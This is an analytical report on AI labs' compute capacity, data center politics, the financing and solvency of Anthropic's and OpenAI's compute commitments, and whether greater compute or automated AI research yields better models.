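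The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a data center moratorium until Texas has new rules on the centers' water and power use, air quality and property rights, according to Stanciuc. Lawmakers could adopt such rules in the session that runs until mid-2027. James Talarico, the newly elected senator, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

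Anthropic probably has more at stake in Texas than OpenAI. Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4-gigawatt site under construction there, is mostly for Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's three Stargate sites in Texas total 4.4 gigawatts. A moratorium on new projects might exempt sites already under construction, but it could still stop expansions or new power plants that need permits.

OpenAI plans an 8-gigawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohio residents favor a temporary ban on new data centers. Nine Ohio towns voted to ban data centers outright or limit them to 25 megawatts. None is in Pike County, but one is Piqua, where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Voters there also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

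Local governments elsewhere are restricting data centers without a public vote. The government of Loudoun County, Virginia, a major center for the industry, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

### What OpenAI promised the neighbors

Two days after the elections, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also offered financial guarantees to protect other customers if a project is late or canceled, and said it wouldn't ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

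The promise covers less of OpenAI's capacity than it seems to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) says the promise applies to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, but OpenAI rents most of its capacity, and SB Energy will own the Ohio campus. OpenAI has proposed rules that would protect residents whoever the builder is, but lawmakers would have to adopt them. Duke University says it is also unclear who would enforce earlier promises by Microsoft and Anthropic, or whether those promises bind the developers the companies hire.

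The promise may matter in Georgia, for example, where OpenAI plans a 3.2-gigawatt campus for $30 billion, according to Collins (2026) in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*. That is about $9 billion per gigawatt, so the money probably pays for buildings and power equipment but not chips.

### Results so far

| Project | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's capacity for Anthropic | Nearly 1 GW running by the end of 2026 | The Indiana campus alone has about 1.04 GW of IT power |
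| SpaceX's Colossus 1 for Anthropic | Available in May 2026 | Delivered, with more capacity rented since |
| Stargate, Abilene | 1.2 GW by mid to late 2026 | About 0.6 GW running in April 2026 |
| Stargate expansion in Texas | Larger campus | Rejected |
| OpenAI's UK project | New site | Paused because of high energy costs |
| OpenAI's Norway project | New site | Dropped |

Amazon's Indiana campus is the best example of a large site being ready on schedule, assuming Epoch AI's figure describes machines already in use. The target was fairly easy to meet, because Amazon set it in April 2026, when much of the campus was already running. SpaceX also appears to have delivered. Anthropic spent nearly $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, more than the $3.75 billion that the original SpaceX fee would have come to.

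The last three rows, which come from The Decoder, show a different kind of failure, in which OpenAI stepped back from the projects. Energy costs are the only reason given for any of them. OpenAI still reached its goal of 10 contracted gigawatts in the United States ahead of schedule, so it could replace canceled projects with other contracts, but getting replacement machines running takes longer.

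The gap between contracted and running capacity shows how much each lab depends on future sites:

| | Running, late 2026 | Contracted | Not yet running | Share not yet running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5–6 GW | 22–24 GW | 16–19 GW | 73–79% |
| Anthropic | 3–5 GW | 16–17 GW | 11–14 GW | 69–82% |

OpenAI is waiting for more gigawatts than Anthropic, although the undelivered share of contracted capacity is about the same for both. Some of the undelivered capacity could go into existing buildings, but about a third of OpenAI's contracted total is planned for the Ohio campus, where construction hadn't begun as of September. Anthropic's largest known site is under construction.

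At the rates other tenants pay, Meta's leases that haven't started would cover about 7 gigawatts of buildings, and Google's would cover nearly 3. xAI depends least on new sites, since it could take back most of Colossus by ending Anthropic's lease.

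## Can Anthropic and OpenAI pay for what they have signed?

Anthropic can probably pay its computing bills through 2027, because its revenue nearly covers its costs and it has just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, so it needs new money from investors every year. Both companies owe much more toward the end of the decade, and they can pay those bills only if sales keep growing fast or investors keep funding them.

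### Revenue and costs in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute, including $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

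The loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge for the rise in value of convertible notes.

Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48 to 58 percent of its revenue in one quarter (Makhana Mornings, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*, 2026), so its revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. In the first half of 2025, its compute costs were twice its revenue (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026), which means it earned only about 50 cents in revenue per dollar of compute.

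The premium on short-term capacity could explain the whole decline in what Anthropic earned per dollar of compute. To keep earning $2.08 per dollar, Anthropic would have had to spend $1.7 billion less on compute in the third quarter. A premium of about 50 percent would account for that difference, because the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity would have cost $3.3 billion without it. SpaceX's price per gigawatt suggests that the real premium was higher. Lower prices for customers also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

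OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10.0 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the full loss was at least $13.5 billion.

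OpenAI hasn't published its compute costs for the quarter. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would mean about $14 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue for that quarter.

| $ billion, except per-dollar figures | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
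| Compute costs | 5.6 | Nearly 10 | Not known | About 14, estimated |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 | Not known | About $0.70 |
| Operating result | +1.0 | −0.6 | Not known | −13.5 or worse |
| Operating result without stock pay and some other charges | +2.2 | +2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |

The two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Suppose a cloud provider sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20. A lab using Anthropic's method would record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while one using OpenAI's would record $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, so the difference doesn't affect the comparison of losses.

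It makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. OpenAI would have needed about $24 billion of revenue, more than twice what it reported, to earn $1.72 per dollar of compute.

OpenAI's adjusted loss is shrinking relative to its revenue, from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar. Annualized revenue reached roughly $50 billion at the end of September, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. Costs also rose by $4.1 billion between the two quarters while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so growth has not yet started to narrow the gap between them.

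### What Anthropic has to earn by September 2027

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, nearly all of it for compute. The revenue it needs depends on how much it earns from each dollar of compute:

1. Third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the bill.
2. At $1.72 per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need $121.6 billion, or 1.8 times that rate.
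3. At $2.08, it would need $147.1 billion, or 2.2 times that rate.
4. If revenue grew by the same percentage every quarter, it would have to grow by about 25 percent to reach the lower amount and by about a third to reach the higher one.

The worse ratio, $1.72, requires less revenue, but Anthropic would only roughly break even again. A ratio of $2.08 would restore the profitability of the second quarter.

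It could manage with less revenue if it held its other costs down. Those costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge. If they stayed at that level, $93 billion of revenue would cover all its costs, and reaching that would take growth of about 13 percent a quarter.

All of these rates are lower than the third quarter's revenue growth of 47 percent, but that was down from 144 percent the quarter before. If growth kept falling by two thirds every quarter, Anthropic's revenue for the year would be only about $82 billion, and it would have to pay some of its bills from savings. Renting more capacity at short notice would add to those bills.

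The payments become harder to cover from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when they average $117 billion a year. Covering them at the same two ratios would take $202–244 billion of revenue a year, about three to three and a half times the current rate.

Very little of that revenue is under contract. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reports that as of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes in the first year. Anthropic is offering large customers lower prices to move to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

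Anthropic reported a net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September, according to Rijo, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. That is strong evidence of demand today, but these customers could also cut their spending quickly.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by a larger multiple than Anthropic's to cover its compute payments. Bernstein expects OpenAI to pay $614 billion by 2030. If $50 billion of that falls in 2026, the rest averages $141 billion a year, about 3.5 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's payments through 2030 average $106 billion a year, or 1.6 times its revenue on the same basis.

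### The share sale and earlier fundraising

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At that price, $81.3 billion equals about 980 million shares. Two days earlier, Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million, with an option for another 124 million, so it seems to have enlarged the sale in those two days.

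Existing shareholders planned to sell 23.6 million of the shares. If they sold that many, they received about $2 billion and Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. Anthropic planned a separate $26 billion share placement, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The proceeds of the public sale bring that to about $226 billion.

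1. With third-quarter revenue and other costs, Anthropic would fall about $26 billion short in the year to September 2027.
2. After that it would fall about $72 billion short each year, because its payments rise.
3. The money would run out around the middle of 2030.
4. Payments under the contracts with no fixed price would bring that forward to about mid-2029.

This is a fairly comfortable cushion, and the $26 billion placement would add to it. But if revenue fell, the money would run out much faster, and lenders might withdraw the credit.

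OpenAI has no such cushion that outsiders can check. At its third-quarter rate, it would lose about $44 billion a year on an adjusted basis, and a share sale as large as Anthropic's would cover less than two years of those losses. Losses differ from cash outflows, but a company that loses this much has to keep finding investors, and OpenAI's stock market listing has slipped to 2027.

Private investors paid for much of Anthropic's earlier growth. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) lists a $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round in May. About $15 billion of the May round came from large cloud companies, which had promised it earlier. This is probably the roughly $10 billion from Google and $5 billion from Amazon that Zinner found in the prospectus.

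### What the suppliers put in

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have agreed to provide more money, but with conditions:

| Supplier | Provided so far | Still available | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion for shares | Up to $20 billion, until December 2030 | Revenue targets, and terms in some of Anthropic's other compute contracts |
| Amazon | About $5 billion for shares, and $6.2 billion of older loans still outstanding | Up to $15 billion | $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity |
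| Broadcom | Not reported | Up to $42 billion | Only for rent on chips |

Google can postpone its payments if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, so this money may not be available when Anthropic most needs it. Anthropic says it has met such targets in the past. Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes, so it helps while Anthropic is growing but is of little use if Anthropic is trying to cut back.

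Broadcom's $42 billion arrangement lets Anthropic postpone rent on equipment. In place of the quarterly fees Anthropic owes, Broadcom accepts notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic never receives cash from these notes, and the interest is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At 9 percent a year, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate rises to 13 percent for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

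Some of the money Anthropic spends with its suppliers comes from those same suppliers, an arrangement that critics of AI financing often call circular. But the suppliers are putting in much less than Anthropic has agreed to pay them. Google has provided or promised up to $30 billion and will receive at least $121.3 billion. The $77 billion still available from the three suppliers is about 15% of Anthropic's $517 billion in commitments. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors.

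### One chip lease, step by step

Leases let Anthropic use chips without first finding the money to buy them. The best-documented one is the five-year TPU lease described earlier. In the analysis by Epoch AI, the money moves like this:

1. AI XPV Platform, the company set up for the deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, which also include Blackstone and several banks.
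2. The lenders hand over the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying and Broadcom has the racks sold, Broadcom covers what AI XPV still owes to the protected lenders, up to $29 billion.

The lenders chose between different levels of risk:

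| Loan | Amount, $ billion | Interest | Broadcom's protection | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No | Last |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted after AI XPV had borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing, and the racks sold for $14 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get the $14 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $16 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose all $4.5 billion. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay $29 billion and the A1 and A2 lenders would lose $1 billion. A default late in the lease would do less damage, because Anthropic would have paid off much of the debt by then.

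Broadcom's promise saves at most 2.75 percentage points of interest on the A2 loans, or $660 million a year. Broadcom accepts the risk because it sells more chips this way.

Google plays a similar role for the buildings. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack sites intended for Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or pay to end it. Google insures the lenders against a default by Fluidstack, not Anthropic, but Fluidstack would probably struggle to pay without Anthropic as a customer. Even with Google's backing, the Lake Mariner debt has an interest rate of 7.75 percent, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays.

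Epoch AI concludes that lack of financing is unlikely to hold back the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. I would put more weight on the backing for those loans, because only $4.5 billion, about 9 percent, came without some support from Broadcom or Google.

That support may be hard to extend. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI in the same way by 2028. In the same proportions as the first lease, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of loans and up to $580 billion of promises from Broadcom, less whatever the labs had already repaid. But the market is still growing. In November, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* on a Broadcom-backed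 deal nearly twice as large as the one Epoch AI describes.

### The dispute over buying too much

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that other labs were buying compute recklessly. In December 2025 he said that "there are some players who are YOLO-ing", slang for taking risks without thinking about the consequences. In February 2026 he said some companies had "not written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. He didn't name anyone, but Kim took the December remark to be about OpenAI's Sam Altman.

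A lab has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Amodei therefore preferred to plan for weak growth, so that Anthropic could still meet its obligations if demand was lower than expected.

OpenAI answered in its April memo to investors, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". It argued that a shortage of compute limits what a lab can offer, and that Anthropic's customers were suffering for its "short-sightedness". OpenAI said it could serve hundreds of millions of people and be more generous to developers. Kim agreed, and complained that Claude was often unusable because of high demand.

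Anthropic then bought on a scale close to OpenAI's. Around December 2025 it planned to spend $180 billion on servers through 2029, and by November 2026 it owed $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. In effect, Anthropic admitted that its first plan was too small. Amodei's rule could still be right, because even a cautious forecast rises a lot when revenue grows twelvefold in a year.

OpenAI's spending forecast through 2030 also rose by $150 billion between February and July, so neither company seems able to predict its needs to within $100 billion.

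The 2026 shortage shows that Anthropic ordered too little compute for that year and paid heavily for it. But the lab with more compute doesn't always earn more. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter, while it was short of capacity and had fewer machines than OpenAI.

Capacity is short in 2026, but customers may not want all that is due in 2029. Labs, cloud providers and neoclouds have all ordered more capacity at the same time, and prices could fall if most of it arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI have already cut some prices.

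Buying too much compute could also be a longer-lasting mistake than buying too little. If Anthropic needed 25% less than it has contracted for between October 2027 and the end of 2030, it would pay up to $95 billion for idle machines. Spending on short-term capacity, at the third-quarter rate of $5.0 billion a quarter, would take nearly five years to reach that amount. This comparison favors caution, but it leaves out the customers a lab loses during a shortage, who may never come back.

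### How Google and Meta pay

Google and Meta can pay for most of their construction from profitable businesses that existed before the AI boom. In the third quarter of 2026, cash from operations covered about 83 percent of Alphabet's capital expenditure and 94 percent of Meta's. The rest came from savings and investors.

If demand for AI disappoints, Google will still have its search business and Meta will still sell advertising on Instagram. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to fall back on. Google and Meta could also slow their construction, although the contracts and leases they have signed limit how much.

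### Who loses if demand falls short

In a mild slump, Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, as the company would be spending its savings on capacity it didn't need. SpaceX would probably lose next, because Anthropic can cancel its lease with SpaceX and avoid roughly $100 billion of payments. The three big cloud providers would still get their minimum payments.

A slump that left a lab unable to pay would spread the losses much further:

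| Who | What they could lose |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Part of the $276.2 billion Anthropic owes them, and the value of their Anthropic shares |
| Broadcom | Up to $29 billion on the lease described above, and any rent it had agreed to postpone |
| Lenders without protection | Up to $4.5 billion on the same lease |
| Oracle | Part of its roughly $300 billion contract with OpenAI |
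| Nvidia | Up to $105 billion on OpenAI's Ohio campus, and its $30 billion investment in OpenAI |

These are upper limits. A cloud provider that loses a customer keeps its machines and can rent them to someone else, and one that hasn't yet built the capacity can cancel construction. But providers would be competing for new customers when demand was weak. Landlords and neoclouds would have the most trouble, since many depend on one or two tenants and have borrowed against the rent.

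## Does more computing produce better models and faster research?

More computing produces better models, but the leading labs have too similar amounts of compute for that alone to determine which has the best model. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold between 2023 and early 2025, which accounts for most of the progress at the frontier. OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic, but less than twice as much. That advantage is probably worth two to six months of progress, and one unusually good or bad training run can outweigh it.

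### How compute becomes an advantage

A lab can use extra compute for larger training runs, experiments, AI agents that do research, or serving customers. Axios notes that the same limited capacity has to serve current customers and train future models, so a lab short of compute has to choose between them.

| Use of compute | What the lab gains | What can limit the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | A more capable model | Too little good data |
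| Experiments | Better methods, which improve every later run | Too few good ideas to test |
| AI agents doing research | More research labor | Tasks that only people can do, and too little compute to test the agents' ideas |
| Serving customers | Revenue, and answers that take more reasoning | Demand |

These uses feed one another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the process as a loop:

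1. Researchers find better methods, which raise "algorithmic efficiency". If efficiency triples, a lab needs only a third as much training compute to reach the same level of ability.
2. Higher efficiency and more training compute together produce a more capable model.
3. The more capable model helps researchers find the next methods.
4. It also brings in money, which pays for more compute.

Most of the collected estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency are between threefold and tenfold, but one is only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. A lab therefore benefits from compute both when it trains a model and when its experiments reduce the compute needed for later training.

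### How labs divide their compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs behind its products, and the rest to experiments and other training that customers never used. They cite similar proportions for Chinese companies.

The title of You's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* also implies a limit on the share of compute used to serve customers. If experiments took more than half of all OpenAI's compute and 90 percent of its research compute, then research as a whole took at least 56 percent, leaving at most 44 percent for customers. That share may well have risen since 2024, because agents use much more compute than chatbots.

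Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute goes to AI agents doing research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The current share could still be small, since a rise from 0.05 to 5 percent would be 100-fold.

The small share for final runs means that a lab with less compute can still train a model as large as its rival's. Suppose one lab has 170 units of research compute and the other has 100:

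1. The larger lab spends 10 percent, or 17 units, on its final run and has 153 left for experiments.
2. The smaller lab also spends 17 units on its final run, which is 17 percent of its total, and has 83 left.
3. The two final runs are equal, but the larger lab has 1.8 times as much compute for experiments.

A lead in capacity may therefore show up less in the next model than in the methods available for the one after it.

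### The case that scale decides

OpenAI made this case to investors in its April 2026 memo, "Compute is the ballgame". Kim quotes its claim that "scale is now a real differentiator". The passages Kim quotes are mostly about serving customers, and they were supported by demand at the time. Usage of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, had grown 15-fold in a year.

OpenAI was also promoting itself to investors when it told them in a memo that its infrastructure gave it a structural lead, since both it and Anthropic were moving toward stock market listings (Quartz, 2026). In the memo, OpenAI projected that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and described its own growth as "materially ahead and widening".

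That forecast now looks wrong. Measured AI later projected that Anthropic would have 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those points would bring it to at least 8.7 gigawatts at the end of 2027. If OpenAI has 12 by then, it will have about 1.4 times as much as Anthropic, the same ratio as at the end of 2025, though the gap in gigawatts will be wider.

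Better evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), an MIT study of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used to train it. They then separated the effect of compute from the effects of progress shared by the whole field, methods particular to one company, and characteristics unique to individual models.

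Among frontier models, compute accounted for 77 percent of performance for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the data, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best late one. Shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, far less than the actual 5,000-fold increase. On a harder mathematics test, compute still accounted for nearly three quarters of the top score.

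The study has two weaknesses as a guide to late 2026. Its data end before agents became a large business. It estimates training compute from a model's size and the amount of text the model learned from, so it leaves out experiments and probably much of the later training that teaches models to reason and use tools.

Large labs may also gain more from new methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that many improvements work better at larger scale. Efficiency rose by a factor of tens of thousands for frontier developers, while small developers gained little more than they would have from better hardware.

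Suppose ability normally equals efficiency multiplied by compute, so that 1.7 times the compute gives 1.7 times the ability. In an extreme case, a lab could use new methods only up to the level its compute supports. Then 1.7 times the compute would also let it use 1.7 times as much efficiency, and its ability would be 2.9 times as high. The real effect is probably much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues add that the methods may suit large scale only because labs that expected to grow looked for methods that would.

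Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. In October 2026, the company attributed this result to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This only partly supports the case for more compute, because Google also reorganized DeepMind that summer, and the reorganization's effect is hard to separate from that of the added compute.

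### Turning a ratio into months

On most of the measures compared earlier, OpenAI has between 1.33 and 1.7 times as much compute as Anthropic. A ratio like that is easier to judge as time. Suppose a lab's compute triples every year and a rival has 1.7 times as much. The lab needs this long to reach the rival's present level:

1. After *t* years its compute has grown by a factor of 3 to the power *t*, so *t* has to satisfy 3^*t* = 1.7.
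2. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 1.7 ÷ ln 3 = 0.53 ÷ 1.10 = 0.48 years.
3. That is 5.8 months.

The answer depends heavily on how fast compute grows:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Lead at 1.33 times the compute | Lead at 1.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 2025 | 2.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 3-fold | OpenAI's gigawatts in the same years | 3.1 months | 5.8 months |
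| 2.5-fold | Epoch AI's example for OpenAI through 2027 | 3.8 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.7-fold | What OpenAI needs to reach 30 GW by 2030 | 6.5 months | 12 months |

The first two rows differ because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electrical capacity tripled. The last row matters most for the long contracts described earlier, because if growth slows toward the end of the decade, a lab that is behind will take longer to close the same gap.

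The conversion assumes that both labs grow at the same steady rate, that their chips are similar, and that suppliers deliver on time. It doesn't work for xAI, whose compute for its own models hardly grew in 2026, because a lab that isn't growing never reaches its rival's present level.

A six-month lead in compute is also unlikely to give a lab a six-month lead in ability, because methods improve at the same time. If efficiency triples every year at both labs, their effective compute grows ninefold a year, and the 1.7-fold lead equals 2.9 months of growth. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the lead equals less than two months.

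The answer is similar for test scores. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7-fold, so 1.7 times the compute adds about 3.4 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out at most 19 months earlier, in February 2025. At that pace, a gain of 3.4 points takes four months at most. By the MIT estimate, the same extra compute would raise a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

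These estimates could be too low if large labs do benefit more from new methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the index, assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale. The paper had too little data on frontier models of different sizes to test this assumption.

The lead is also small compared with the ordinary variation in how efficiently models use compute. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Frontier models probably vary less, since companies test a recipe before spending billions of dollars on a run, but one disappointing run could still erase a 1.7-fold lead.

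### What labs have done with less compute

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in 2026 despite having less computing capacity. This is good evidence that a lab can win customers without having the most compute, but weaker evidence about the quality of the models. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and paying subscribers, whereas OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people, many of whom pay nothing. The shortage may even have raised Anthropic's revenue per chip, because the company increased prices for its heaviest users. The amount of capacity Anthropic has signed for since then suggests that it saw the shortage as a problem.

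The falling price of AI is a second argument against scale. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If power use fell as fast as cost, work that filled a 1-gigawatt data center would need about 77 megawatts a year later. A small lab could then offer last year's best performance cheaply.

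But the leading labs benefit from the same trend, and they can use the compute they save to train better models. In the MIT data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, while the compute used to train the best model rose 5,000-fold. Falling compute requirements therefore help a follower most in serving customers who don't need the best model.

Customers who choose a cheaper model sometimes give up very little. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points on the Intelligence Index at $3.26 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at about 74 cents. A lab that could sell only the cheaper model would compete for most of the same work.

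Chinese labs are the most interesting test of whether more computing produces better models. Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek are families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged such models "not too far behind in quality". 肖 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, even ranked the Chinese labs' best models above the two that Google released in May and July. That comparison somewhat favors the Chinese labs, because both Google models belonged to its smaller, cheaper Flash line.

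Public figures for Chinese labs' compute are poor. The five American companies probably have the most compute of any AI developers, so each Chinese lab presumably had less at the end of 2025 than xAI, which had roughly 620,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of OpenAI's total. Chinese labs also need less capacity to serve customers, because other companies can run their open-weight models on their own machines.

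Being a few months behind on so much less compute looks like a refutation of scale, but the arithmetic says otherwise. Suppose a follower's compute triples every year, just as the leader's does, and the follower can use every new method:

| Follower's compute | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 6 months | 4 months |
| A tenth of the leader's | 13 months | 8 months |

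A lag of several months is therefore about what one would expect if compute mattered a great deal and methods spread freely, but it is doubtful that methods do spread freely. Followers can read published research, study other open models, and train on a stronger model's answers (a technique called distillation), but all of these depend on earlier work by others.

If the leaders kept their methods secret, followers would fall further behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up, concludes that secrecy could slow them substantially, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field shared some progress.

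Chinese labs don't seem to rely only on other labs' discoveries. Like OpenAI, they use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and a lab that only copied proven methods would need far fewer experiments. This is only moderate evidence of independence, because some of the experiments may be attempts to reproduce American labs' work. It would be stronger evidence if Chinese labs took the lead and held it.

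### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

Compute could matter much more, or much less, once AI does most AI research. A lab with better agents might find so many improvements that it no longer needed the most chips to compete. Or the agents might produce ideas faster than the lab could test them, in which case the lab with the most compute for experiments would have the advantage.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace compute, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that more labor can make up for scarce compute if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, more of either labor or compute is of little use without more of the other.

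A newer review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), also calls the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody has established how fast the experiments need to grow. The data are old too, ending just before coding agents spread through the labs.

Human labor can also limit the pace of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. In this framework, a better AI model gets more research out of each chip and also reduces the number of tasks that require humans. More chips without a better model only speed up the work that AI can already do.

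Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or compute:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1 percent increase in effort brings about a 1 percent increase in efficiency.
2. A 1 percent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index.
3. To keep the loop going, each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.
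4. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is about 9 percent per point.

By this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to reach the threshold, even with the engineers' figure, which is probably too high. The effect per point is probably rising, so newer models may be closer.

In the same framework, a lab with 1.7 times as much compute for research agents can run 1.7 times as many of them. By an older estimate of how quality trades against quantity, a rival could get the same benefit from a model that scored 1.8 to 3.5 points higher. Training a model with 1.7 times the compute raises its score by at least about that much, so a lab short of chips for agents could make up for it with a better model.

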